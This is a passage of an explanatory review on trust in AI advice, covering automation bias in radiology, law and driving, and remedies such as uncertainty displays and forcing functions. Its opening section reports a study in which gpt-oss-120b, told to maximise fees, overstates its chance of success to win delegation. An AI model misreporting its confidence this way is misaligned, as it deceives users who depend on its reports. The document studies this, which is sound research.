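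from bluffing: w + 0.15(1 − w)

from telling the truth: 1 − w

If w is above about 0.46, bluffing is better for the agent than telling the truth, so it bluffs on every hard task. Below that level, it bluffs only some of the time. It cannot always tell the truth, because a user who expected only truthful reports would blame any failure on bad luck (even easy tasks fail 15% of the time), and the agent would then lose nothing by bluffing. In the simplest case, it bluffs just often enough that one failure leaves the user undecided about whether to hire it again.

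An agent whose reputation is strong enough to survive a failure always bluffs, however much it values the next round. A good reputation does not guarantee honest reports here, because it can make dishonest ones safer. The opposite distortion, giving a low report on an easy task, can happen only if the user thinks the agent is more likely to be strategic than honest.

### How a language model played the game

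Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI language model, play the agent and used a formula for the user's decisions. They told the model that it was a strategic and able agent and that it should maximise its fees. They also told it what the user believed about it and its true chance of success, so a false report could not come from misjudging its own ability.

In 4,000 trials, the model reported high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and 56% of hard ones. The researchers varied the user's beliefs and the weight on the current round. These were the results for hard tasks where the user would trust a high report:

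| User's trust after a failed bluff | Rate of bluffing | w = 0.05 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.45 | w = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survives | Predicted | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Survives | Observed | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
| Does not survive | Predicted | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |
| Does not survive | Observed | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |

The model responded to w, the weight on the current round, roughly as the theory predicts for an agent with a fragile reputation. Its rate of bluffing changed little while w was below the threshold of 0.46 and increased when w was above it. But it followed the same pattern when its reputation was secure and it could have bluffed every time without losing the next fee. The close match in the bottom two rows is also partly a result of averaging, because the predicted rates below the threshold ranged from 14% to 93% depending on the user's beliefs, while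 the model's stayed between about 52% and 62%.

The model's estimates of the user's behaviour help explain why it bluffed less than predicted. Before choosing a report, the model had to state its estimate of the payoff from each one. When the user was certain to delegate after a high report, its answers implied only a 68% chance of delegation. When its reputation was secure, it estimated that it would receive less than half of the next round's fee, although it would receive the whole fee whatever it reported. In 95% of the trials where its estimates favoured one report, the model chose that report. However, it wrote the estimates and the choice in the same response, so this does not prove that the estimates caused the choice.

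The model also exaggerated its chance of success on real mathematics questions. Even outside the game, its confidence averaged 82%, while 73% of its answers were right. Inside the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 percentage points to 19. Its confidence also became less useful for finding errors, because the difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers fell from 29 points to 14.

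These experiments show that a model can estimate its chance of success accurately and still report something else when it has an incentive to, so training it to estimate that chance better would not be enough to make its reports accurate. They do not show that chatbots in ordinary use try to win more work, because the researchers tested one model, assigned it a strategic role and told it what to maximise. The rate of bluffing on hard tasks also varied with the wording of the prompt, from 56% to 86% across five versions.

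Arghal and colleagues also calculated how much a user would lose to the model's exaggeration if she took every report at face value. Having an honest agent available would leave her better off than doing every task herself, and the exaggeration would remove 68% of that gain. If every agent were strategic and fewer than 64% were able, she would do better with no agent at all. A sceptical user who knows how often the agent bluffs would recover less than a third of the 68% loss. She can decide more wisely whether to delegate, but she still cannot tell which of the agent's confident reports are true.

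## Why mistaken trust persists in high-stakes work

People who trust a machine too much should come to trust it less as they see it make mistakes, but in much professional work this happens slowly or never. Errors may be rare, checking may take a lot of time or effort, feedback may arrive late or not at all, and a machine may do well on one task and badly on another that looks the same.

These conditions encourage automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without checking it. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in doctors' use of software, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Confident wording and flattery can make it worse, but it also occurs with machines that use neither.

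### Errors are rare

Suppose an AI assistant gives a wrong answer 2% of the time, and one error does not make another more likely. The chance that a user meets no error in 50 uses is:

0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36

Even if users recognised every error they met, more than a third would have seen none after 50 uses. A user needs 149 uses to have a 95% chance of meeting at least one.

Colleagues can therefore disagree about the same system just because of luck. If 100 people each use it 50 times, about 36 will see no errors and about 26 will see two or more.

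A clean record also does little to distinguish a good system from a much better one. Suppose a user thinks the error rate is equally likely to be 2% or 0.2%. After 50 uses without an error, the chance that she has the better system is:

0.998⁵⁰ / (0.998⁵⁰ + 0.98⁵⁰) = 0.71

That leaves a 29% chance that the system makes ten times as many errors as she hopes.

Rare errors may also be harder to spot. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard Medical School, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss a larger share of diseased cases as the disease becomes less common. In North American breast screening, about 0.4% of cases are cancer. Wolfe was talking about tumours, but someone checking a reliable AI's answers is also looking for rare errors.

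### Checking is costly

A check is worth making when:

error rate × share of errors caught × loss from an uncaught error > cost of the check

If 2% of answers are wrong, a check catches 80% of errors, and each uncaught error costs $10,000, one check saves on average:

0.02 × 0.8 × $10,000 = $160

The user should check the answer if checking takes less than $160 of her time and money. If she asks the same assistant to suggest a restaurant, where a mistake would cost her $50, a check would save 80 cents on average, so she can reasonably skip it. A $20 check is worth making only when a mistake would cost more than $1,250. The same record of accuracy can therefore justify skipping checks on small matters but not on serious ones.

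People can carry habits from low-stakes tasks into high-stakes ones. A lawyer who has used a chatbot for months to reword emails has had little reason to check its work. If she then asks it for legal precedents and doesn't check those either, she is applying a habit that was sensible for emails to a task where errors do far more harm.

She may also underestimate the error rate. If a run of good results convinces her that only 0.1% of answers are wrong, she will think a check worth $160 is worth $8 and refuse to spend $20 on it.

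The person who decides whether to check may also not bear the full loss. If $9,000 of the $10,000 would fall on someone else, the check is worth only $16 to her. She might skip it even if she knows exactly how reliable the assistant is, so better-calibrated trust would not solve this problem.

Some answers are much harder to check than others. Looking up whether a court case exists takes minutes, while confirming a diagnosis may require further tests and a second specialist. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that users defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. We would expect this from the formula, because a difficult check takes more work and probably catches fewer errors.

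### Feedback is late or absent

The calculation for 50 uses is correct only if the user notices every error. If she notices only one in four, she finds an error in 0.5% of uses, and her chance of finding none in 50 uses rises from 36% to 78%.

Feedback in mammography can be slow. If a radiologist clears a scan that contains a small tumour, the cancer may not be found for years, and she may never hear of it if the patient goes to another hospital. Researchers who test mammogram readers face the same delay. One team, whose experiment is described below, used laboratory results or three years of follow-up to establish the right answers.

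The doctor's decision can also determine which errors she discovers. If the AI marks a scan as suspicious and she orders a biopsy, the result shows whether the AI was right. If the AI finds nothing and she agrees, she orders no biopsy. She will therefore see many of the AI's false alarms but few of the cancers it missed, and could conclude that the AI is too cautious even when it misses too many cancers.

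### Reliability varies between tasks that look alike

An overall error rate can conceal large differences. Suppose 90% of a user's questions are easy for the assistant, which gets 1% of them wrong, and 10% are hard, with an error rate of 11%. The overall rate is again 2%:

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.11 = 0.02

A $200 check saves only $160 on average, so it does not seem worthwhile, but on a hard question it would save 0.11 × 0.8 × $10,000 = $880. A user who could recognise the hard questions would check only those. If the hard questions look like the easy ones, she will either check too little or pay for many checks she does not need.

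A model's success on a long task can mislead users about its reliability on shorter ones. In December 2025 the research organisation METR estimated how well Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, completed tasks of different lengths, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model could complete tasks of about 4 hours 49 minutes half the time, but that tasks had to be as short as 27 minutes for it to succeed 80% of the time. On these figures it would fail more than a fifth of one-hour tasks, though someone who had watched it finish a five-hour task might expect it to complete almost all of them.

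Task length did not reliably predict difficulty either. A commenter on the forum post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* noted that the model had succeeded on about a quarter of tasks lasting two to four hours and about half of those lasting four to sixteen hours.

These are past measurements of one model, and they were imprecise. METR's 95% confidence interval for the longer figure ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The following month, METR expanded its set of tasks, increasing the number that last eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The difference between doing a task sometimes and doing it reliably matters most in work where one failure in five would be unacceptable.

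### Doctors and wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists who believed an AI system was helping them rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging. The system's first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
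|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could check each suggestion against the image, but the ten correct suggestions had made the AI seem more reliable than it turned out to be. They had some reason to trust it, because a system that was wrong 30% of the time, as this one was afterwards, would get ten in a row right less than 3% of the time. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that the figures do not apply directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. The figures also do not show how the radiologists would have rated the same images without the AI.

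In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten experienced readers from the British breast screening programme judged 60 cases unaided, then judged them again six weeks later with a commercial AI. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%.

Eye-tracking cameras showed that readers' gaze paused slightly less often on these images, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47. This small change seems unlikely to explain the whole drop in detection, so the absence of a warning probably also changed how readers interpreted what they saw.

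The readers rejected some of the AI's suggestions. On 14 cancer-free scans that the AI wrongly marked as suspicious, they were right 39% of the time with the AI and 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers want developers to focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms. Median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more, so setting the AI to mark more areas could slow the work.

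In this small pilot study, the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, and everyone read them without its help first. The results show that readers can rely on the absence of an AI flag, but the drop could be much smaller or larger in ordinary screening.

An AI's false alarms can mislead less experienced scan readers more than experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's blood vessels. On scans that the AI wrongly marked, inexperienced readers chose the rating "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers chose it in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

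With language models, a wrong diagnosis can also come with a plausible argument. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

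Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points across all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases averaged about 28 points. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, though this was optional. The doctors had training and other sources to check against, but neither prevented the loss. The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because every doctor received it.

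Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested a more interactive system. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and in some of them an AI displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. The doctors' top three diagnoses included the correct one in 74.6% of cases with the AI and 62.3% without it.

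When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. The rate among doctors who could not see it shows that people often make the same mistakes as an AI without its influence. The 17-percentage-point difference was not statistically significant. The company that makes the assistant employs at least one of the researchers, so an independent test would be valuable.

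If these results hold in practice, AI can improve doctors' decisions overall while causing some errors they would otherwise have avoided. Doctors would then have mostly good experiences with the system, and so little reason to become more careful about the cases where it misleads them.

The order in which doctors see information may matter too. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which doctors deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. Because they had already seen the suggestion, their own judgement was no longer an independent check on it.

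Expert checking sometimes works well. In a trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists identified most of the false statements made by a medical AI called AMIE, and cardiologists working with it made fewer errors overall. The cardiologists reported clinically significant false statements in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. Users who see errors this often are regularly reminded to check, as users of a more reliable system would not be.

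### Lawyers and invented citations

A lawyer can look up a case to check that it exists, which is far easier than confirming a diagnosis. Yet courts keep finding AI-invented cases in documents that lawyers and others have filed. AI developers call such false output "hallucination".

An early example is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided in June 2023. For that case, Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions, lists ten fabricated cases from a lawyer who had used ChatGPT. The database also records two decisions from November 2025. A Canadian tribunal found that a lawyer had relied on a "British Columbia Fraudulent Transactions Act" that does not exist. A British tribunal referred a matter for professional discipline after a lawyer cited one invented case and misrepresented four others. The database does not name a tool in either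 decision, so the use of AI in them is an inference.

A lawyer can catch an invented case by looking up the citation, but has to read the judgment to catch a real case that the AI has misdescribed. Florida's court rules now require filers to verify that their authorities exist and that the citations are accurate, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

Rare errors do not seem to be the main reason that mistaken trust in AI legal research tools persists. UNC Law Library cites research by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that these tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they retrieve real documents before answering. At the lower rate, a lawyer would have only a 16% chance of getting ten answers in a row without a hallucination, so she would soon learn to be careful if she checked them.

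An AI's invented citation has the same format as a real one, so a lawyer who does not look it up sees no sign that it is false. An opponent or a judge points out the error after she has filed the document, and until then the AI appears to have saved her an afternoon's work.

Riana Pfefferkorn, who analysed the database for Stanford, found that people representing themselves, rather than lawyers, accounted for most of the American cases (quoted in Willison, 2025). Checking is probably harder for people without a lawyer, because they may not have access to a legal database or know how to tell whether a judgment supports their point.

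The number of known cases has grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported about 712 decisions worldwide in Charlotin's database in December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year. The software vendor Vaquill put the total at 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. More people may be using AI tools, and judges may be better at noticing invented citations, so the rise is not evidence that the tools have become less accurate. The database also omits false citations that no court detected.

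### Drivers and partial automation

Partial driving automation steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. A driver who has travelled many miles without needing to intervene has little evidence that paying attention is useful.

*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, examines two crashes from early 2024 that involved Ford's hands-free driving system, BlueCruise. In each crash, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, a Ford travelling at more than 70 mph at night hit a stationary vehicle. The investigators found no record of the driver or the car braking or steering before impact in either crash. Three people in other vehicles died, and the two Ford drivers had minor injuries.

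The NTSB found that the San Antonio driver was looking at the car's infotainment screen and relying too much on the automation. At 74.7 mph, a car travels about 220 feet during a two-second glance. The driver of the car in front had just changed lanes to avoid the stationary vehicle, so an attentive driver could probably have avoided it too.

Ford had also installed a camera that tracked the driver's gaze and triggered an alert if she looked away for too long. But even a brief glance at the road reset the timer. If the alert sounded after five seconds, a driver who repeatedly looked away for four and a half seconds and back for half a second would never hear it, even though she was watching the road only 10% of the time. The NTSB concluded that such systems need to assess patterns of glances over a longer period.

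The cars also had collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, but these systems probably could not handle a stationary vehicle approached at highway speed in the dark. All the checks therefore failed in the same situation. A driver who had seen the car slow smoothly behind moving traffic might not have expected it to have much more trouble with a stationary vehicle.

The NTSB attributed the Philadelphia crash to alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and to distraction, probably by a phone, that stemmed from over-reliance on the automation. The driver was also driving about 27 mph over the limit through a work zone. Ford's camera could not tell watching the road from looking at a phone held in front of it. David Shepardson of Reuters reports that Ford pointed to the driver's impairment and said it would seriously consider the NTSB's recommendations.

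Two crashes cannot show how often drivers rely too much on partial automation, or whether it prevents more crashes than it causes. The NTSB found that the data American regulators collect on these crashes are probably incomplete, and the data transmitted to Ford did not include direct signs of a crash, such as whether an airbag had deployed. Like individual drivers, Ford and its regulators may therefore lack the feedback they need to judge the system.

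### How reliance can weaken checking

People need skill and effort to check a machine's work, but those who rely on the machine may lose skill and put in less effort. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 1,222 people.

Some participants worked on a series of problems with GPT-5 available beside the questions, while others worked without AI. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone tried three more problems unaided. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty. These are the results for the final three problems:

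| Experiment | Task | Solved: had used AI / no AI | Skipped: had used AI / no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fractions | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| 2 | Fractions | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| 3 | Reading comprehension | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably overstated the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants who had AI could pass by copying the AI's answers. The second experiment screened everyone beforehand with a test taken without AI, and the difference in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

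How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those with access to it said they mainly asked for answers. They later solved 65% of the problems alone, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints or clarification. But participants chose how to use the AI, so differences between the people may explain part of the gap. Those who said they had not used it solved 89%, more than the group that never had access.

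Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers make unaided work feel slower and harder. People who rarely work alone may also lose their sense of what they can do.

The experiments lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately afterwards, so they do not show whether the effect lasts or builds up. Because the AI had the correct answers, the experiments also did not test whether people became worse at catching its mistakes. But a person who cannot solve a fraction problem, or gives up on it, will struggle to tell whether an AI has solved it correctly.

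Evidence from longer use is mixed in quality. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse later without it, though a version designed as a tutor reduced the harm. They also cite a colonoscopy study that raised the possibility that doctors lose skill after working with AI. That study was observational, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed.

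A loss of skill would make checking less worthwhile. In the earlier example, a check that caught 80% of errors saved $160 on average. If the user's skill declined until she caught only 40%, the check would save $80. She would then have a reason to skip a check that cost $100, even though the AI was no more accurate than before. If skipping checks weakened her skill further, each check would save even less.

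### The cost of rejecting good advice

People can also lose by trusting an accurate system too little. Suppose a professional working alone makes a $10,000 error in 10% of cases, while an AI does so in 2%. Errors would cost an average of $1,000 per case if she works alone and $200 if she accepts the AI's answers unchecked. If a $100 check catches 80% of the AI's errors, using the AI with the check would cost an average of $140 per case. Checking is the best choice here, but refusing to use the AI is much worse than trusting it blindly.

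Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found a possible example in medicine. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, doctors diagnosed difficult cases either with conventional resources alone or with GPT-4 as well. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that doctors with GPT-4 scored only slightly higher than those without it (76% compared with 74%), even though GPT-4 scored 92% on its own.

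The trial did not test why. Some doctors may have seen the right diagnosis and rejected it, which would be under-trust. Others may have asked questions that never produced it. The national security experts in Logg and colleagues' research are a clearer case of under-trust, because they saw advice and largely disregarded it.

The 2023 mammography experiment also contains evidence of under-trust. Even very experienced radiologists gave a different rating about 18% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct. Inexperienced radiologists rejected about 20% of the correct suggestions and misrated about 80% of the images with incorrect ones. They rated about 62% of the 40 images correctly, but would have scored 70% if they had accepted every suggestion, including the 12 wrong ones.

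Under-trust can persist for some of the same reasons as over-trust. A doctor who ignores a correct suggestion may not learn for years, or ever, that it was correct. The harm is also less visible to everyone else. Charlotin can count invented citations because judges write about them, but when a lawyer avoids AI and misses a precedent that would have won her case, usually no court decision records the mistake.

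## What helps people rely on AI when it is right and not when it is wrong

Making people warier of an AI's advice is easy, but wariness alone can make their decisions worse. Suppose an insurance clerk and an AI disagree about whether each of 100 claims is honest, and the AI is right about 70 of them. Without a remedy, the clerk accepts 80% of the AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong. The table compares this with a remedy that lowers his acceptance of all advice to 60% and one that lowers only his acceptance of wrong advice.

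| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 56 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 62 |
| Less reliance on all advice | 42 of 70 | 18 of 30 | 54 |
| Less reliance on wrong advice only | 56 of 70 | 18 of 30 | 68 |

Both remedies reduce over-reliance by the same amount, but he makes eight fewer correct decisions with one and six more with the other. Measuring only over-reliance would not reveal this difference. Among the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, remedies improved appropriate reliance in seven, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.

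### Changing what people see

Explanations should help users check an AI's advice. If the AI highlights the part of a scan that led it to suspect cancer, a radiologist can see whether that part is a tumour or a harmless fold of tissue. But explanations also persuade, and a user who can't find the flaw in a fluent defence of a wrong answer just has another reason to accept it.

In an experiment from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), as described in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), a language model's explanations raised people's trust in both its right and its wrong answers. Clickable sources encouraged people to accept right answers and discouraged them from accepting wrong ones. The 2025 paper also reports that people's reliance depended on whether an explanation contained inconsistencies. Readers can notice a contradiction without knowing the right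 answer, and a source gives them evidence from outside the model.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. If an AI draws a route through a maze, a user can trace it faster than he could find his own. But a doctor may need longer to check a page of argument for a diagnosis than to make the diagnosis herself, so she has little reason to read it critically.

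Showing the AI's uncertainty should direct users' attention to the answers most likely to be wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways of showing it. The 192 participants, none of whom worked in medicine, each answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a language model that was right on four and wrong on four. Some saw only the model's answer. Others also saw either a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on the words with higher uncertainty.

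| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 |
| Each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 |

Shading individual words raised people's agreement with the AI by about six percentage points both when it was right and when it was wrong, so it reduced under-reliance and increased over-reliance. None of the displays significantly changed how well people told right answers from wrong ones, and the smaller difference for the whole-answer bar could be due to chance. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences.

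The diagram of steps instead affected how often participants checked the AI's answers. Those who saw it followed links less often and searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for those shown no information about uncertainty. One explained that the tool seemed to have summarised all the key information. Participants who saw the diagram searched more when the AI was wrong (34% of the time) than when it was right (16%), so it may have helped them decide which answers to check, but their own answers were no more accurate.

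An uncertainty display can separate good answers from bad only as well as the scores behind it. Villavicencio and colleagues chose to keep the model's own scores, which often show too little uncertainty when the model is wrong. They also calculated and drew uncertainty differently at each level of detail, so they cannot say how much of the result came from the level itself. Participants did not answer before seeing the AI's response, so some would have agreed with it anyway. Steyvers and colleagues' simulation of well-matched wording suggests that better scores might help more.

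Developers can also warn people about a system's limits before they use it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings on 418 British adults, who rated how much they trusted an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Some received a basic introduction without examples. Others also saw examples in which the AI was confident, examples in which it was unconfident, or one of each. A final group saw both kinds of example and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's assessment.

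Disclosing this weakness had a small and inconsistent effect. The researchers compared trust in individual assessments with six measures of the AI's performance. People who knew about the weakness differed significantly from those who had received the basic introduction on only three of these measures. It made no difference whether the examples showed the AI confident or unconfident. Scores on a broader questionnaire about trust in the system did not differ after the researchers controlled for people's general readiness to trust AI and other background differences.

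The set of lesions people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how closely their trust matched the AI's performance, and the type of introduction explained about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience matters more than advance information. But part of the 31% probably comes from how the calibration score is calculated. The AI's accuracy varied between sets, so two people who gave identical ratings to different sets would get different scores. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

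Participants never learned which assessments were correct, which may be why their trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. They also made no decisions about the lesions, so the experiment cannot show whether disclosure reduces over-reliance or under-reliance. A general disclaimer may become even less effective after people have seen it many times. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which tested such a disclaimer with a language model, acknowledges that the disclaimer's effect might not last in long-term use.

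### Changing how people decide

Some designs, which researchers call "cognitive forcing functions", prevent users from accepting the AI's advice immediately. Users may have to give their own answer first, wait, or explain why the AI could be wrong. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis serve the same purpose.

If a doctor decides before she sees the AI's suggestion, any disagreement is a reason to look again. However, in the re-arrest predictions that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, deciding first seems to have improved how much people relied on the AI but not their choice of when to rely on it.

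*AI Watchdog* reports that forcing functions have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations when people make a single decision. But in a study of 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Extra time doesn't help people who don't use it or don't know enough to find the error.

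Questions may be more useful than pauses because they can direct users' attention to the part of a case that matters. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several ways of supporting high-stakes decisions. When the AI asked users questions, they followed its suggestions more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong. Detailed reasoning from the AI, feedback from people and comparisons between options had little effect on how well users chose when to rely on it. The result is promising, but it does not show that every question will help. Asking "Does the patient take blood thinners?" may reveal a particular mistake, whereas "Are you sure?" prompts doubt about right and wrong advice alike.

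*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which making users consider why an AI might be wrong reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. However, users often found the most effective designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome. Interrupting users too much can also increase mental effort, worsen performance and lower trust.

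A 30-second pause on each of 200 cases also adds up to 100 minutes, which a hospital might accept for cancer diagnoses but not for appointment reminders. Pausing only on cases where an error would be serious or the AI has often failed before takes less time, but someone has to know which cases those are.

### Changing what people know about the AI

People can learn how reliable an AI is, and perhaps where it fails, by finding out which of its answers were right. In experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people gave an answer, received advice from a helpful or a consistently unhelpful language model, and could then change their answer. Without feedback on the right answers, they did not significantly adjust to how good the model was.

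Feedback reduced over-reliance on the unhelpful model but did not eliminate it. With feedback, the unhelpful model persuaded people who had been very confident in their own answers only 21% of the time, which was not significantly above chance. Without feedback, models persuaded similarly confident people 44% of the time. Even with feedback, the unhelpful model persuaded people who had been unsure of their answers 61% of the time, compared with 89% in a separate experiment without feedback.

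Feedback did much less to reduce under-reliance. People's reliance on a helpful model rose only slightly with experience because it was already high. In one experiment, they followed language models 83% of the time from the first trial. So feedback helped people resist bad advice without making them reject good advice. However, they only had to learn whether a model was good or bad, which is easier than learning which answers to reject from a model that is usually right.

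*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found that people used an AI less after seeing it make more errors, but errors on easy tasks did not put them off significantly more than errors on hard ones. The 577 participants could use the AI to make diagrams, and the researchers made it fail 10%, 30% or 50% of the time on either easier or harder diagrams. Anthis and colleagues suggest that future experiments should vary whether the pattern of errors is easy to learn. Until people can recognise such a pattern, seeing more errors gives them a reason to use the AI less but doesn't help them choose when to use it.

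*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes several ways feedback can fail. A person's stated belief about the AI may not change, may change too little, or may change without affecting how much she relies on it. These failures need different remedies. A lawyer who has not noticed a chatbot's errors needs clearer feedback, but one who knows about them and still doesn't check its answers because she has a deadline to meet needs more time.

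Training can also improve people's calibration without making them better at the task. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), participants learned to tell blast cells (immature blood cells) from other cells while seeing an AI's probability estimates. Some saw its original estimates, and others saw estimates the researchers had recalibrated to be more accurate. Only those who saw the original estimates became better calibrated, apparently because the AI's cautious estimates made them somewhat more cautious too. They gained little or no advantage in telling the cells apart.

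Teaching people about an AI's particular weaknesses may help more. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Tobias Rieger and colleagues in which explaining an AI's weaknesses improved people's performance with it on a control task. This may help more than Ventura and colleagues' disclosure because people can use the information more easily. An operator who knows that a controller reacts late to cold milk can take over when a cold batch arrives, but knowing that small changes to a photograph can alter an AI's verdict doesn't let a patient tell whether a particular verdict is wrong.

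### Live estimates of misplaced trust

A system could also track whether a user trusts it too much or too little and respond during the conversation. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot to test this idea. It estimates the user's trust and the system's trustworthiness on a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracts one from the other:

trust gap = estimated user trust − estimated trustworthiness

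The estimate of user trust depends mostly on whether the user accepts the chatbot's answers, and partly on her ratings. If the gap is larger than a set threshold, the chatbot displays a warning. It tells a user who seems to trust it too much to check the output carefully, and one who seems to trust it too little that the system generally performs well. The language model may also be instructed to correct or explain its answer.

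Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, which produced 144 recorded steps. Researchers secretly planted flaws in some answers and lowered the trustworthiness estimate each time. In one legal session, a planted flaw reduced the estimate from 0.73 to 0.49 while the participant's estimated trust stayed at 0.88, so the system recorded a large excess of trust. But she had not yet rated the flawed answer, and at the next step her estimated trust fell to 0.65. Part of the apparent over-trust was therefore due to a delay in the system's measurements.

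People's estimated trust did not change after 16 of the 25 recorded declines in the system's trustworthiness. The fixed warning also had little effect. Estimated trust stayed the same on 21 of the 26 steps where the system detected over-trust and displayed only the warning.

Corrections narrowed the gap between the user's estimated trust and the system's trustworthiness score on all six occasions when the system had detected over-trust. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers counted each correction as evidence of trustworthiness, which raised the score and narrowed the gap even if the user's trust didn't change. On three of the six occasions, the user's estimated trust rose.

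Another problem was the starting score, which Ding and colleagues set at 0.925, the language model's result on a general test of knowledge. Participants' initial trust averaged 0.66, so every session began with a finding of under-trust before the participant had seen an answer. Their caution may have been justified, because a high score on a general test does not show how well a model will handle a particular employment dispute. The thresholds also did not work as intended. Legal tasks had the strictest threshold because errors there seemed riskiest, but they triggered the fewest interventions.

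The testbed shows that software can record both estimates during a conversation and act on the difference between them. It has not shown that the estimates are accurate or that live warnings improve calibration or decisions. Researchers assigned the trustworthiness scores by hand and chose when to intervene, often after a user's trust had fallen. Ding and colleagues make no causal claims. They propose automating the scores and randomising the interventions next.

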